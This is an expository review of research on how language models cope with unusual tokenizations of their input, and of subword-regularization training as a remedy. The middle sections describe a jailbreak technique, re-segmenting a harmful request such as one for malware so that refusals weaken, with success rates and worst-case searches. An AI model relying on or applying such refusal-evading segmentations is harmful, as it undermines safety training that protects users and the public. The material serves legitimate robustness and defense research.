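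Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force digits to be grouped from the right, which raised accuracy on addition from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators worked about as well as commas, but separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help. Most of the loss of accuracy from left grouping occurred on problems where the sum had more digits than either number being added. GPT-3.5 scored 8.25% on those problems with left grouping, and nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and an error in the fourth, where the second token begins.

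The problem persists in newer models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 adds long numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three, which is exactly when the two groupings coincide. Some developers now build the better grouping into the tokenizer, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token (*Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, 2026), so splitting its tokens further leaves numbers unchanged. This may explain part of Qwen's high retention on mathematics.

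How a model writes its answer can matter as well. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained tiny models to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens of the problem and the answer separately. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however the problem was tokenized. But three-digit numbers are too short to be split into misaligned groups, so the experiment couldn't test their effect. When Zheng and colleagues changed only how the prompt was tokenized, Llama's score still nearly doubled.

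### Where the ability comes from

To find out when models acquire this robustness, Zheng and colleagues compared successive training stages of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, a model family built on a Llama base model. They gave each version character-level instructions and scored the output on the share of its words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words, on its grammar, and on how often a judge model preferred it to the output for the canonical prompt.

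The base models, which had only been pretrained, produced gibberish. At best, 32% of their words were on the list. The gibberish was sometimes relevant to the question, though. For example, when a user who liked to host guests asked for a recipe, one base model wrote about "gauests at your hoome". Supervised fine-tuning brought much of the improvement on all three measures, before any preference optimization.

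The researchers then fine-tuned a base model with one billion parameters several times, changing one part of the procedure each time:

| Change to the fine-tuning | Output for character-level prompts |
|---|---|
| None | Coherent, with 79% of words on the list |
| Compute the loss on the instruction as well as the response | Still coherent |
| Replace the chat template with "Question" and "Answer" labels | Still coherent |
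| Join instruction and response with no template | Incoherent, 7% |
| Drop the instructions, cut each response in two and present the first part as the user's turn | Incoherent, 18% |

Computing the loss only on the response therefore isn't the cause. The model needs both examples in which one party gives real instructions and another answers, and a template that separates the instruction from the answer.

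Zheng and colleagues suggest that models treat unfamiliar segmentations as misspelled text. A base model has learned to continue a text in the same style, so it imitates the apparent mistakes. A fine-tuned model has learned to answer fluently regardless of how the instruction looks.

They tested this explanation on single words with Llama 3.1 8B. They first asked each model to repeat a word, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded on 90.8% of character-level words and the tuned model on 92.0%, so both recognized most of the words. They then showed each model a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word in character-level tokens and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. These results support the first part of the explanation, that models confuse character-level tokens with misspellings.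 The second part, that base models write gibberish because they imitate mistakes, fits the template experiments, but no experiment tested it directly.

*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) provides further evidence that models can understand unfamiliar segmentations before fine-tuning. It measured how well OLMo 2 7B predicted a passage in canonical form after reading a re-segmented copy. The model's average loss fell from about 2.5 to 0.06 per token, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the right token from 8% to 94%. This ability grew during pretraining.

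They also found a sharp improvement on programming problems during supervised fine-tuning. However, the model's performance on canonical prompts improved at the same time, so they conclude that robustness improves with general ability and isn't a separate skill. General ability can't fully explain Zheng and colleagues' results, because their third measure compares the outputs for two segmentations of the same prompt.

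Unfamiliar segmentations can also be harder for a model to understand than misspellings. OLMo 2 solved more of the programming problems when Jain and colleagues added typing errors to the instructions than when they re-segmented the instructions. The two changes may not be equally strong, though, since each typing error affected only one letter of a token.

### Rebuilding words from letters

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how three instruction-tuned models process text split into separate letters. At each layer, the researchers compared the model's internal state at every letter with its token embeddings and listed the five closest tokens. They then measured the share of the prompt's canonical tokens that appeared in these lists. At the best layer, the share was about 96% in Gemma 2 9B, 51%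 to 55% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 56% to 71% in Llama 3.2 3B.

The models depend on these rebuilt words. Removing the part of the internal state that corresponds to them lowered accuracy substantially when the removal started in the early layers, but had little effect when it started in the late ones. Blocking the exchange of information between letters of the same canonical token followed a similar pattern. In one example, the researchers spelled out a question about the capital of France letter by letter and blocked this exchange only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from over 99.9% to 18%, with Rome at 17% and Berlin at 12%. The model still answered with a city, but it could no longer reliably identify the country in the question.

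The share of recovered words doesn't predict robustness across model families. Qwen recovered fewer words than Llama but lost only 2 to 9 percentage points on the four benchmarks, while the smaller Llama model lost 31 to 36. Within a family, size made a large difference. With character-level segmentation, Qwen 2.5's accuracy on easy science questions fell by 24.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 6.7 at 3 billion and 2.3 at 7 billion. But size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, since the older Mistral 7B fell from 83.5% to 25.1%, about the level of guessing.

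### Newer models and other languages

The main replication with newer models is by Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. They tested two models from 2025, along with Llama 3.1, on six tasks in 27 languages. Their random segmentations could also cross canonical boundaries. The average losses, relative to the canonical score, were:

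| Model | Random | Character-level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's losses are about twice those in Zheng and colleagues' English tests, although the tasks and the sampling method differ too. English was among the most stable languages. When Ghosh and Jyothi used only random segmentations at most 5% longer than the canonical one, accuracy on science questions fell from 88.0% to 87.9% in English but from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, so longer prompts can't explain all of the loss in accuracy.

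In earlier work, Zheng and colleagues found that models did better on short-answer tasks than on multiple choice, and suggested that a model recovers once it can read its own output, which is in canonical tokens. This finding did not hold up in the multilingual tests, where short-answer tasks were generally more sensitive to unfamiliar segmentations.

The tokenizer also determines how many unfamiliar segmentations a text can have. Ghosh and Jyothi left several languages out of their main comparison because Qwen3's tokenizer already splits their text almost into individual characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 possible segmentations with Qwen3's tokenizer and about 10⁶⁰ with Gemma 3's. Accordingly, random segmentation reduced accuracy in Gujarati less for Qwen3 (1.7 points) than for Gemma 3 (4.2 points), but Qwen3 was also less accurate to begin with.

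The benefit of instruction tuning against other disturbances varies between models. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) tests models by blocking tokens they would otherwise be likely to output. In the mildest version of this test, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B retained 90% of its correct GSM8K answers and the base version retained only 25%, while both versions of Llama 3.1 8B retained about 15%.

### What this means for harmful requests

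Given these results, poor comprehension is unlikely to protect the more robust models from misuse. If Qwen 2.5 retains over 90% of its performance when a prompt is tokenized letter by letter, it can probably follow a harmful request in the same form. Its safety then depends on whether it still refuses. A weaker model such as OLMo 2 is more likely to give a muddled answer, but that protection shrinks as models improve.

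Models learn to give usable answers to re-segmented prompts during supervised fine-tuning, which is also when refusal training usually begins. A base model might understand such a prompt and still reply with gibberish. The ability to answer carried over to segmentations absent from the training data. Refusals might carry over too, especially if they depend on the words that the model rebuilds in its early layers.

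## Whether refusals hold when a request is segmented differently

In a paper presented in July 2025 at the computational linguistics conference ACL, Geh and colleagues tested whether refusals carry over to unfamiliar segmentations. They gave Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 a harmful request segmented in many different ways, without changing its text, and scored the answers with StrongREJECT. Refusals weakened as the segmentation moved away from the canonical one, but this experiment used only one request.

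### Scores at growing distance

The distance of a segmentation is the number of its tokens that don't appear in the same place in the canonical segmentation. If the canonical segmentation of "cats" is [cat, s], then [ca, t, s] has distance 2, because "ca" and "t" are new, and [c, a, t, s] has distance 3. Most segmentations of a long string have distances near the middle of the range, so a plain random sample would contain few that are very close to the canonical one or very far from it. Geh and colleagues therefore sampled separately at each distance.

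Their request asked for malware that would disrupt a financial institution. At each distance they drew 16 segmentations and generated 32 responses to each, which makes 512 responses per distance for each model. The canonical segmentation tended to have the lowest score, meaning the safest answers. The curves then differed:

- Llama 3's scores rose with distance and then fell again.
- OLMo 2's scores seemed to keep rising.
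- For Gemma 2, the researchers describe no separate shape beyond the general pattern.

They suggest that Llama 3's scores fell at large distances because the model gradually lost the meaning of the request. The StrongREJECT score makes this plausible, because it combines two things:

average score = (share of requests answered) × (average score of those answers)

The following invented numbers show how a hump can arise even if refusals only ever become rarer:

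| Distance | Share answered | Score of those answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 2% | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 40% | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Large | 60% | 0.2 | 0.12 |

A large rise from near zero almost certainly means that the model refused less often. A later fall may mean that the model started refusing again or that it gave worse answers, and the average alone can't show which.

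Geh and colleagues suggest that OLMo 2 retained the meaning more reliably. Two differences may explain why it nevertheless lost more accuracy than any other model in Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks. First, the studies compared models of different sizes. In a related comprehension test, Geh and colleagues list 1 billion parameters for Llama 3, 2 billion for Gemma 2 and 7 billion for OLMo 2, whereas Zheng and colleagues' Llama had 8 billion. Second, OLMo 2 coped better with open-ended instructions, which resemble harmful requests more than quiz questions do. When a judge model compared OLMo 2's answers to character-level and canonical versions of these instructions, it preferred the character-level answers 38.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

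Distance is also hard to separate from fragmentation. A segmentation with many new tokens must split the text into many tokens, so the most distant ones consist largely of single characters and very short pieces. The curves could reflect unfamiliar token boundaries, longer inputs, or both.

### How far one request can be trusted

The request is about 100 characters long, so the experiment produced tens of thousands of responses per model. These show precisely how the models behave on that request, but not how much the curve would vary between requests, which could be a lot. With canonical segmentation, Llama 3 averaged .023 on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests, but .176 and .272 on two smaller collections. If a model only narrowly refuses a request, a small change in segmentation might be enough to make it answer, while it might refuse another request at every distance.

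Segmentations selected to weaken refusal score higher than canonical ones across many requests, not just the malware request. On AdvBench, the mean score rose from .023 to .275 for Llama 3, from .020 to .150 for Gemma 2, and from .015 to .214 for OLMo 2. These means are still far below 1, so the models often refused or gave poor answers even with the selected segmentations. Those segmentations are also unusually bad cases, and a randomly chosen one would probably weaken refusal less.

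*SafeDecoding* (2024) provides some evidence on random segmentations. It compares defenses against attacks, including one that re-segments every prompt at random and one that has a model paraphrase it. The comparison includes harmful requests with no attack added, taken from two collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. The table gives the share of responses that contained no standard refusal phrase, followed by GPT-4's harm rating from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

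| Model and requests | Original | Paraphrased | Re-segmented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, AdvBench | 8%, 1.34 | 14%, 1.58 | 30%, 1.58 |
| Vicuna 7B, HEx-PHI | 17%, 1.58 | 23%, 1.71 | 33%, 1.74 |
| Llama 2 7B, AdvBench | 0%, 1.00 | 2%, 1.00 | 0%, 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B, HEx-PHI | 2%, 1.01 | 3%, 1.02 | 15%, 1.04 |

In three of the four rows, re-segmentation removed many more refusals than paraphrasing did, but the harm ratings were nearly the same, so most of the additional responses without a refusal phrase must have been fairly harmless. A search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" can count a confused reply as a non-refusal. Both models date from 2023, and the random segmentations may have been milder than the distant ones in Geh and colleagues' experiment. Even so, the results are a reason to doubt that the malware curve is typical.

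### The argument that refusal depends on canonical input

Geh and colleagues' explanation can be set out in four steps:

1. Refusal training moves probability from harmful answers to refusals, but mainly for canonical inputs.
2. A request keeps its meaning for the model when its segmentation changes.
3. What the model learned about meaning extends to more segmentations than what it learned about refusing.
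4. For some segmentations, the model therefore understands the request but doesn't refuse it.

The claim about meaning has the best support. Larger studies of comprehension support it, as does a small test by Geh and colleagues, who used 15 multiple-choice questions and sampled 128 segmentations at each distance. Accuracy declined smoothly with distance instead of collapsing as soon as the segmentation changed.

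The malware curve and the AdvBench means support the claim about refusal training. They are evidence that refusals weaken outside the canonical segmentation, at least for these models, which the training loss alone could not show.

The third step is the least certain. Geh and colleagues point out that pretraining uses an enormous amount of text, which lets a model learn the meaning of many segmentations indirectly, while safety training uses comparatively little data. They conclude that a full solution might require making safety part of pretraining. However, they did not test this explanation directly by varying the amount of safety data. Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the amount of data is not the full explanation. The habit of answering spread to new segmentations during fine-tuning, so a shortage of fine-tuning data doesn't by itself explain why refusals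 spread less.

### How fine-tuning can help comprehension and weaken safety

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, describe two findings that seem to contradict each other. Zheng and colleagues found that instruction tuning makes models more robust to unfamiliar segmentations, while Geh and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on curated, canonical data makes them vulnerable. The two claims are compatible because they concern different behaviour:

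| Model | Canonical harmful request | Re-segmented harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Continues the text, with no trained refusal | Mostly gibberish |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually refuses | Writes coherently, but refuses less reliably |

A base model has no trained refusals. Fine-tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests in their standard tokenization, and also to respond fluently to any instruction. If fluency generalizes to unusual segmentations better than refusal does, a re-segmented harmful request that produced gibberish before fine-tuning can produce a usable answer afterward. In that case, fine-tuning makes the model more dangerous on unusually segmented input, even though the model is safer on ordinary input.

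Fluency may carry over to new segmentations more than refusal does because most instruction data teaches a model to answer by default, though no experiment has tested this explanation. To refuse, the model has to recognize something harmful in the request. If a new segmentation makes that harder, the model could interpret the request roughly correctly, miss the cue that would make it refuse, and answer.

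Steger and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern outside safety. A Llama model with one billion parameters, fine-tuned on canonically segmented spelling puzzles, became less accurate when the researchers re-segmented the test questions. This shows that a skill learned in fine-tuning can depend on segmentation. But they did not measure refusals, which are a different kind of behaviour from solving puzzles.

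### Whether any strange input would do the same

A rival explanation is that any unusual input weakens refusal and segmentation has no special role. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposes a general version of this idea, called mismatched generalization, in which models can follow many kinds of input that their safety training never covered. Unfamiliar segmentations would be one example. If this explanation is right, changing how a model handles tokens would fix only a small part of the problem.

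Zheng and colleagues found that models confuse character-level tokens with misspellings, which fits the rival explanation. If a model treats a re-segmented request as mistyped text, its refusals may weaken for the same reason they weaken with typing errors.

Misspellings can't show which of the two explanations is right, because a misspelled word is strange input and also reaches the model as unfamiliar tokens. A better test is to make the input strange while leaving the tokens of the request mostly intact. Adding random characters before or after the request does roughly this. Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* that this generally weakened refusals much less than randomly changing characters throughout the request. The result counts against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which all strange input has the same effect, but it doesn't show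 that tokens are the cause, since changing characters alters the spelling of the request as well as its tokens.

The *SafeDecoding* comparison is also inconclusive. Re-segmentation removed more refusals than paraphrasing, but a paraphrase is ordinary text, so the result could reflect either the new token boundaries or the strangeness of the input. Paraphrasing may also make a request sound milder. Separating these explanations would require comparing refusals on re-segmented requests with refusals on canonically encoded ones that are equally hard for the model to understand.

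### Who can choose the segmentation

Most people who use a language model never supply tokens. They send text, and the provider's tokenizer encodes it. As *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing robustness, explains, hosted services typically hide this step and accept only strings. Suppose someone has found a segmentation u of a request x that gets past a model's refusals. To send it to such a service, they have to turn it back into text, and the service then encodes that text in the usual way:

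τ(text of u) = τ(x)

The result is the same for every u. All the segmentations of a request collapse into the canonical one before the model processes it.

A service that accepts token IDs can get the same protection by converting them to text and encoding them again. Geh and colleagues warn that this works perfectly only if tokens and strings correspond one to one, and in practice they don't. In Gemma 2's vocabulary, for example, two IDs stand for the letter "q". They counted 8,381 conflicting pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Re-encoding can therefore alter a token sequence that a user had a legitimate reason to send, for instance in some fine-tuning work that requires control over tokens. It still blocks the attack, because a deterministic tokenizer produces only one token sequence for each string.

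No interface can restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. But they can usually remove refusals in other ways, such as further fine-tuning, so being able to choose the segmentation adds little to what they can already do.

Unfamiliar segmentations can also arise without an attacker. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that developers sometimes remove tokens from a finished model's vocabulary or replace its tokenizer to improve efficiency or support new languages. If a developer deleted the token "enguin" from Llama 3's vocabulary, the tokenizer would have to split "penguin" differently. The new segmentation would be canonical for the modified tokenizer, but the model's original refusal training would not have included it. Encoding text on the server would not prevent this, because the server uses the new tokenizer. A developer could check whether refusals weaken after such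 a change by repeating the safety tests.

The direct risk is small for hosted models with an unchanged tokenizer. The experiment is still a useful test of generalization because it changes only the segmentation and keeps every word of the request the same. Most other attempts to get past refusals add a story, a disguise or extra instructions, and a model that answers may have misjudged what the user wants. If a model refuses a request under one segmentation and answers it under another, it has not learned a rule that depends only on what the text says. The same weakness could appear with text that anyone can type, though the segmentation experiment can't show how often.

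### Newer models

No published study appears to have replicated the refusal experiment on newer models. In July 2026, Ghosh and Jyothi noted that the safety result had been shown only for English. Their tests of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B covered comprehension in 27 languages but not refusals.

Those tests make it hard to predict what a replication would find. Both models coped well with random segmentations, so if they failed to refuse, their answers would probably be less muddled, and so more harmful, than the small Llama 3 model's. But better comprehension might also help them recognize harmful requests. Results could also differ by language, since Ghosh and Jyothi found that models generally lose more comprehension in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces. In those languages, refusals could weaken sooner than in English, or the answers could become useless sooner.

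## Training on randomly varied segmentations

If refusals weaken because refusal training covers only one segmentation of each request, an obvious remedy is to train on many segmentations. Subword regularization, a technique from machine translation, does this by randomly drawing a new segmentation of a text each time the model trains on it. In recent experiments on spelling puzzles, it made a small Llama model almost insensitive to segmentation. No published study appears to have tested it on refusals.

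In refusal training, the method would change what the loss depends on. Write q(u | x) for the probability of drawing segmentation u of request x, and y for the refusal. The loss becomes

loss = −Σ q(u | x) · log p(y | u), summed over all segmentations u of x

Ordinary refusal training is the special case in which q assigns all probability to the canonical segmentation. The sum has too many terms to compute, so Kudo, who introduced the method in 2018, sampled one segmentation per update and relied on many updates to approximate the average. Later methods differ mainly in q.

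### From unigram sampling to BPE-dropout

Kudo draws from the probabilities that a unigram tokenizer gives to segmentations, but first raises each probability P to a power α:

chance of drawing segmentation i = Pᵢ^α / (P₁^α + P₂^α + …)

Suppose a word has two segmentations with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Raising them to the power α = 0.5 gives 0.894 and 0.447, and dividing by their sum gives about 0.67 and 0.33. Smaller values of α flatten the distribution further. In the earlier "cats" example, [cat, s] has 85% of the probability at α = 1, 52% at α = 0.5 and 29% at α = 0.2. Kudo used values between 0.1 and 0.5. Translation improved most for small datasets and for text unlike the training data.

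BPE has no such probabilities. Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019), in *BPE-Dropout*, found a way to randomize it without a new tokenizer. At each step, the algorithm lists every merge it could make, discards each with probability p, and applies the highest-priority merge that remains. It stops when none remain. Take a tokenizer with two merges, a+t and then c+at, and set p to 0.1. For "cat", the possible outcomes are:

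- The algorithm keeps both merges, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and produces [cat].
- It keeps a+t and skips c+at, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, and produces [c, at].
- It skips a+t, with probability 10%. No other merge is possible, so the result is [c, a, t].

Provilkov and colleagues used random segmentations only in training and ordinary BPE afterwards. They measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations. On random subsets of an English–French dataset, the gains shrank as the data grew:

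| Sentence pairs | Ordinary BPE | Dropout on English only | Dropout on both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 26.94 | 27.98 | 28.40 |
| 1 million | 30.53 | 31.09 | 31.23 |
| 4 million | 33.38 | 33.89 | 33.85 |
| 16 million | 34.37 | 34.82 | 33.66 |

With 16 million sentence pairs, varying the segmentation of the French output produced worse translations than ordinary BPE, while varying only the English input still helped a little. On noisy input, the gains reached 2 points even with plenty of data. For refusal training, these results suggest varying the segmentation of the request and keeping the refusal in canonical tokens. They also suggest testing the method on unusual input, since its benefit on ordinary input may be small.

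### Why dropout samples are far from uniform

BPE-dropout produces little variety in its segmentations. Cognetta, Zouhar and Okazaki (2024), in *Distributional Properties of Subword Regularization*, used it with p = 0.1 to segment the word "tokenization" many times. It returned [to, ken, ization] in 97.77% of draws, [to, ke, n, ization] in 1.89%, and all other segmentations in the remaining 0.34%.

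The merge loop causes this. In "cat", only one merge is possible at a time, so skipping it ends the process. In a longer word, other merges continue, and a skipped merge can still be applied at the next step. It is left out only if the algorithm skips it repeatedly or another merge uses up one of its parts. The algorithm therefore usually produces the canonical segmentation, and segmentations that need several skips are very rare. Even for "cat", the split of 81%, 9% and 10% is far from the 33% each that a uniform draw would give.

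The setting p is also hard to interpret. Steger and colleagues applied BPE-dropout to a 15-word sentence with Llama 3's tokenizer and found an average of 0.75 extra splits at p = 0.1, 3 at p = 0.25 and 22 at p = 0.5. A developer who fine-tuned a Llama model with the usual value of 0.1 might leave many short requests unchanged.

Cognetta and colleagues built a sampler that either keeps a word's canonical segmentation or, with a chosen probability, draws uniformly from all its segmentations. It raised English–German BLEU from 28.4 with ordinary BPE to 30.2, against 29.4 for BPE-dropout. The advantage was much smaller for English–Romanian, where the sampler scored 24.1, ordinary BPE 23.6 and BPE-dropout 24.0. They did not test for statistical significance, and the improvement was less consistent on their largest dataset, which had 2 million sentence pairs.

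Sampling uniformly from a word's possible segmentations favours short pieces, because there are more ways to cut a word into several pieces than into two. If every substring were a token, uniform sampling would be equivalent to cutting at each boundary between letters with probability 1/2. "Revolution", which has nine such boundaries, would then get 4.5 cuts on average.

### StochasTok and the segmentations it misses

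A simpler method, *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025), starts from the canonical tokens and splits some of them. It picks a token at random, replaces it with a random pair of vocabulary tokens that spell the same string, and repeats. If the chosen token has no such pair, it skips that step. The number of steps is a fixed fraction of the number of canonical tokens. This fraction, here called the split rate, is 0.1 by default. The method works with any tokenizer and never produces tokens outside the vocabulary, as BPE-dropout occasionally does.

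Sims and colleagues tried to improve models' understanding of spelling by pretraining a 50-million-parameter model on StochasTok segmentations. They then fine-tuned it, using canonical tokens, on questions such as which of four words contains a given letter the most times. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, while an otherwise identical model with canonical pretraining did not. A model already pretrained for 30,000 canonical steps could also learn the questions almost perfectly after 2,000 more steps with StochasTok.

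In a more direct test of robustness, a model trained on StochasTok segmentations of addition problems solved nearly all of them, even under three kinds of segmentation it had not seen in training. A model trained only on problems split into characters did almost as well on that segmentation but scored close to zero on any other. Robustness therefore seems to require training on varied segmentations, since training on small pieces alone was not enough.

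Steger and colleagues, who include Sims, identify two flaws in StochasTok. It favours some segmentations over others, and it can't reach some at all. A small example shows the bias. Add "cats" as a single token to the earlier eight-token vocabulary and apply two StochasTok steps. The possible results are:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| ca, t, s | 3/8 |
| c, a, ts | 1/4 |
| cat, s (the second step picked "s", which can't split) | 1/4 |
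| c, at, s | 1/8 |

The segmentation [ca, t, s] is three times as likely as [c, at, s], mostly because two routes lead to it, through [cat, s] and through [ca, ts].

StochasTok misses some valid segmentations because it splits a token into only two pieces at a time. In Steger and colleagues' example, the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution", so [re, vol, ution] is a valid segmentation of "revolution". StochasTok can't produce it because it would first have to split the word into [re, volution] or [revol, ution], and neither "volution" nor "revol" is a token.

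StochasTok-Uni and Uniform-K are two proposed replacements. StochasTok-Uni samples the number of splits for each canonical token from the same distribution as StochasTok, then draws uniformly from all segmentations of that token with that many splits. Uniform-K draws uniformly from all segmentations of the whole text at a chosen distance from the canonical one, including those whose tokens cross canonical token boundaries.

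### Results on spelling puzzles

The main experiments use the Language Game, a set of multiple-choice questions that Sims and colleagues designed. A typical question asks which of "no", "hard", "by" and "happen" ends with "o". Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 such questions. For the randomized versions, they used ten random segmentations of each question. They then tested the model on 500 questions, first in canonical tokens and then in ten segmentations drawn uniformly from all possible segmentations. They kept the answer options in canonical tokens and counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer.

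| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Split rate | Accuracy, canonical test | Change with uniform segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | −0.1 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

The canonically tuned model's accuracy fell to about 64%. When training used one split for every two tokens, all three random methods removed nearly all of this loss without reducing accuracy on canonical questions. With 500 questions, differences of a point or so could easily be chance. At the lower split rate, the choice of method mattered more, and Uniform-K did best. In further tests, fine-tuning on random segmentations also made GPT-2 XL, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B more robust.

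Pretraining on random segmentations helped less when canonical fine-tuning followed it. Steger and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model with StochasTok and fine-tuned it on canonically segmented puzzles. The model was more accurate than a canonically pretrained one at every level of re-segmentation, but its accuracy still fell as the number of splits grew. Using random segmentations in fine-tuning as well made the model much more stable.

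They also tried to get the benefit without training, by placing ten solved examples before each question. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, uniform re-segmentation of the question lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 70.3% when the examples had canonical segmentations, and from 85.0% to 81.7% when the examples were uniformly segmented too. The segmentation of the examples made less difference on general-knowledge and common-sense questions.

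### Worst-case segmentations

For safety, accuracy on the segmentations most likely to cause a failure matters more than average accuracy, because a person who controls the tokens can look for those segmentations. Steger and colleagues searched for segmentations that made the model as likely as possible to choose a wrong answer. The canonically tuned Llama model's accuracy fell from 94% to 6.1%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning with Uniform-K, the model's accuracy was 69.6%, the best result they report for this test.

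The smaller model shows how much each stage of training contributes. These are its scores on CUTE, a set of tasks such as deleting a letter from a word:

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Canonical test | Worst segmentation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Canonical | 62% | 7% |
| StochasTok | Canonical | 79% | 21% |
| Canonical | Uniform-K | 74% | 43% |
| StochasTok | Uniform-K | 86% | 71% |

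Random fine-tuning helped more than random pretraining, and the two together helped most. The model trained on varied segmentations throughout pretraining still fell to 21% after canonical fine-tuning. The table therefore gives little support for varying segmentations in pretraining instead of in fine-tuning, an approach that Geh and colleagues' argument about the small scale of safety training might suggest.

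These worst cases come from a limited search, and a more thorough one might find lower scores. When the search began from a random segmentation instead of the canonical one, the score fell from 71% to 67% with random training at both stages, and from 7% to 2% with canonical training at both stages.

Steger and colleagues corrected StochasTok's two flaws separately to see which one reduces robustness. One variant could also split a token into three, which let it reach more segmentations but left the sampling bias. Another sampled uniformly, but only from the segmentations StochasTok can reach. All the methods did equally well against the weakest search. Against stronger searches, reaching more segmentations improved robustness, while uniform sampling alone brought no significant improvement. For refusal training, a sampler that leaves out whole groups of segmentations would therefore be a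 bigger concern than one that draws some more often than others.

### The theoretical bound

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a model's output can change when the segmentation does. For two segmentations s₁ and s₂ of the same text, at a distance of at most k, they obtain

‖f(s₁) − f(s₂)‖ ≤ √2 · ‖W‖ · (d/(d−1))² · C₁C₂ · √k

Here f is the model, W its embedding matrix and d the number of dimensions in each embedding. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the weights in the later parts of the model. The derivation has three steps:

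1. Represent each token as a column with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Replacing one token changes its column by a distance of √2, so replacing k tokens changes the whole input by at most √(2k).
2. Multiplying by the embedding matrix stretches this change by at most ‖W‖.
3. The attention and output layers stretch it by at most (d/(d−1))² · C₁C₂.

The bound grows with the square root of k, so quadrupling the number of changed tokens doubles the largest possible change in the output.

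The proof assumes a model with one transformer layer, activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, and embeddings of limited size. Its first step also treats re-segmentation as replacing tokens in place, although splitting a token adds a position and shifts every later token. These assumptions make the formula hard to apply to a real language model. Training affects the formula only through the size of the weights, so the formula can't show by itself that random segmentations make a model more robust.

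The evidence for that link comes from Steger and colleagues, who drew 50 random segmentations of each of a set of common English words and compared the model's internal representations of these with that of the canonical segmentation. Fine-tuning on random segmentations brought the representations closer together, especially in the deeper layers, while canonical fine-tuning did not. This fits the idea that the model learns to treat different segmentations as the same word, at least for the words tested.

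### Why a 29.8-point loss is compatible with high retention

A loss of nearly 30 points seems to conflict with Zheng and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models retain most of their performance under random segmentation. Much of the difference comes from the task. Steger and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter Llama took both kinds of test, with ten canonical examples before each question:

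| Task | Canonical | Uniform segmentation | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Game | 83.9% | 70.3% | 84% |
| School science | 78.1% | 71.3% | 91% |
| Cause and effect | 92.0% | 84.6% | 92% |
| Common sense | 68.3% | 63.0% | 92% |
| Continuing a text | 54.8% | 50.2% | 92% |
| Everyday physics | 81.4% | 79.5% | 98% |
| Social situations | 52.4% | 45.1% | 86% |

The model lost 2 to 7 points on the six general tasks and retained about 92% on average, in line with the earlier results. It lost twice as much on the spelling puzzles, which depend on the letters inside each token. A model can often answer a general question from the overall meaning, even if it misreads a word or two.

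The one-billion-parameter model retained only 68% on the same puzzles. It was smaller, and it had also been narrowly fine-tuned on thousands of canonical questions of the same six types. Either difference could explain why it did worse, and the experiments don't separate them.

The measured drops in refusal on re-segmented requests suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes refusal less robust in at least some models. Developers teach refusal by fine-tuning on a fairly narrow set of canonically segmented examples, as in the Language Game experiments. Refusal also depends on meaning, as the general tasks do, but that similarity alone might predict only small losses.

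### When random segmentation fails to help

Results from low-resource languages give less support for adding random segmentation only at the end of training. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) pretrained BERT models on small amounts of text in English, German, French, Spanish, Kiswahili and isiXhosa. Some models were trained on 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text in one language, and others on 1 gigabyte of English and 100 megabytes of another language. They used BPE-dropout in pretraining, fine-tuning, both or neither, and averaged ten fine-tuning runs for each result. The tasks were recognizing paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding names.

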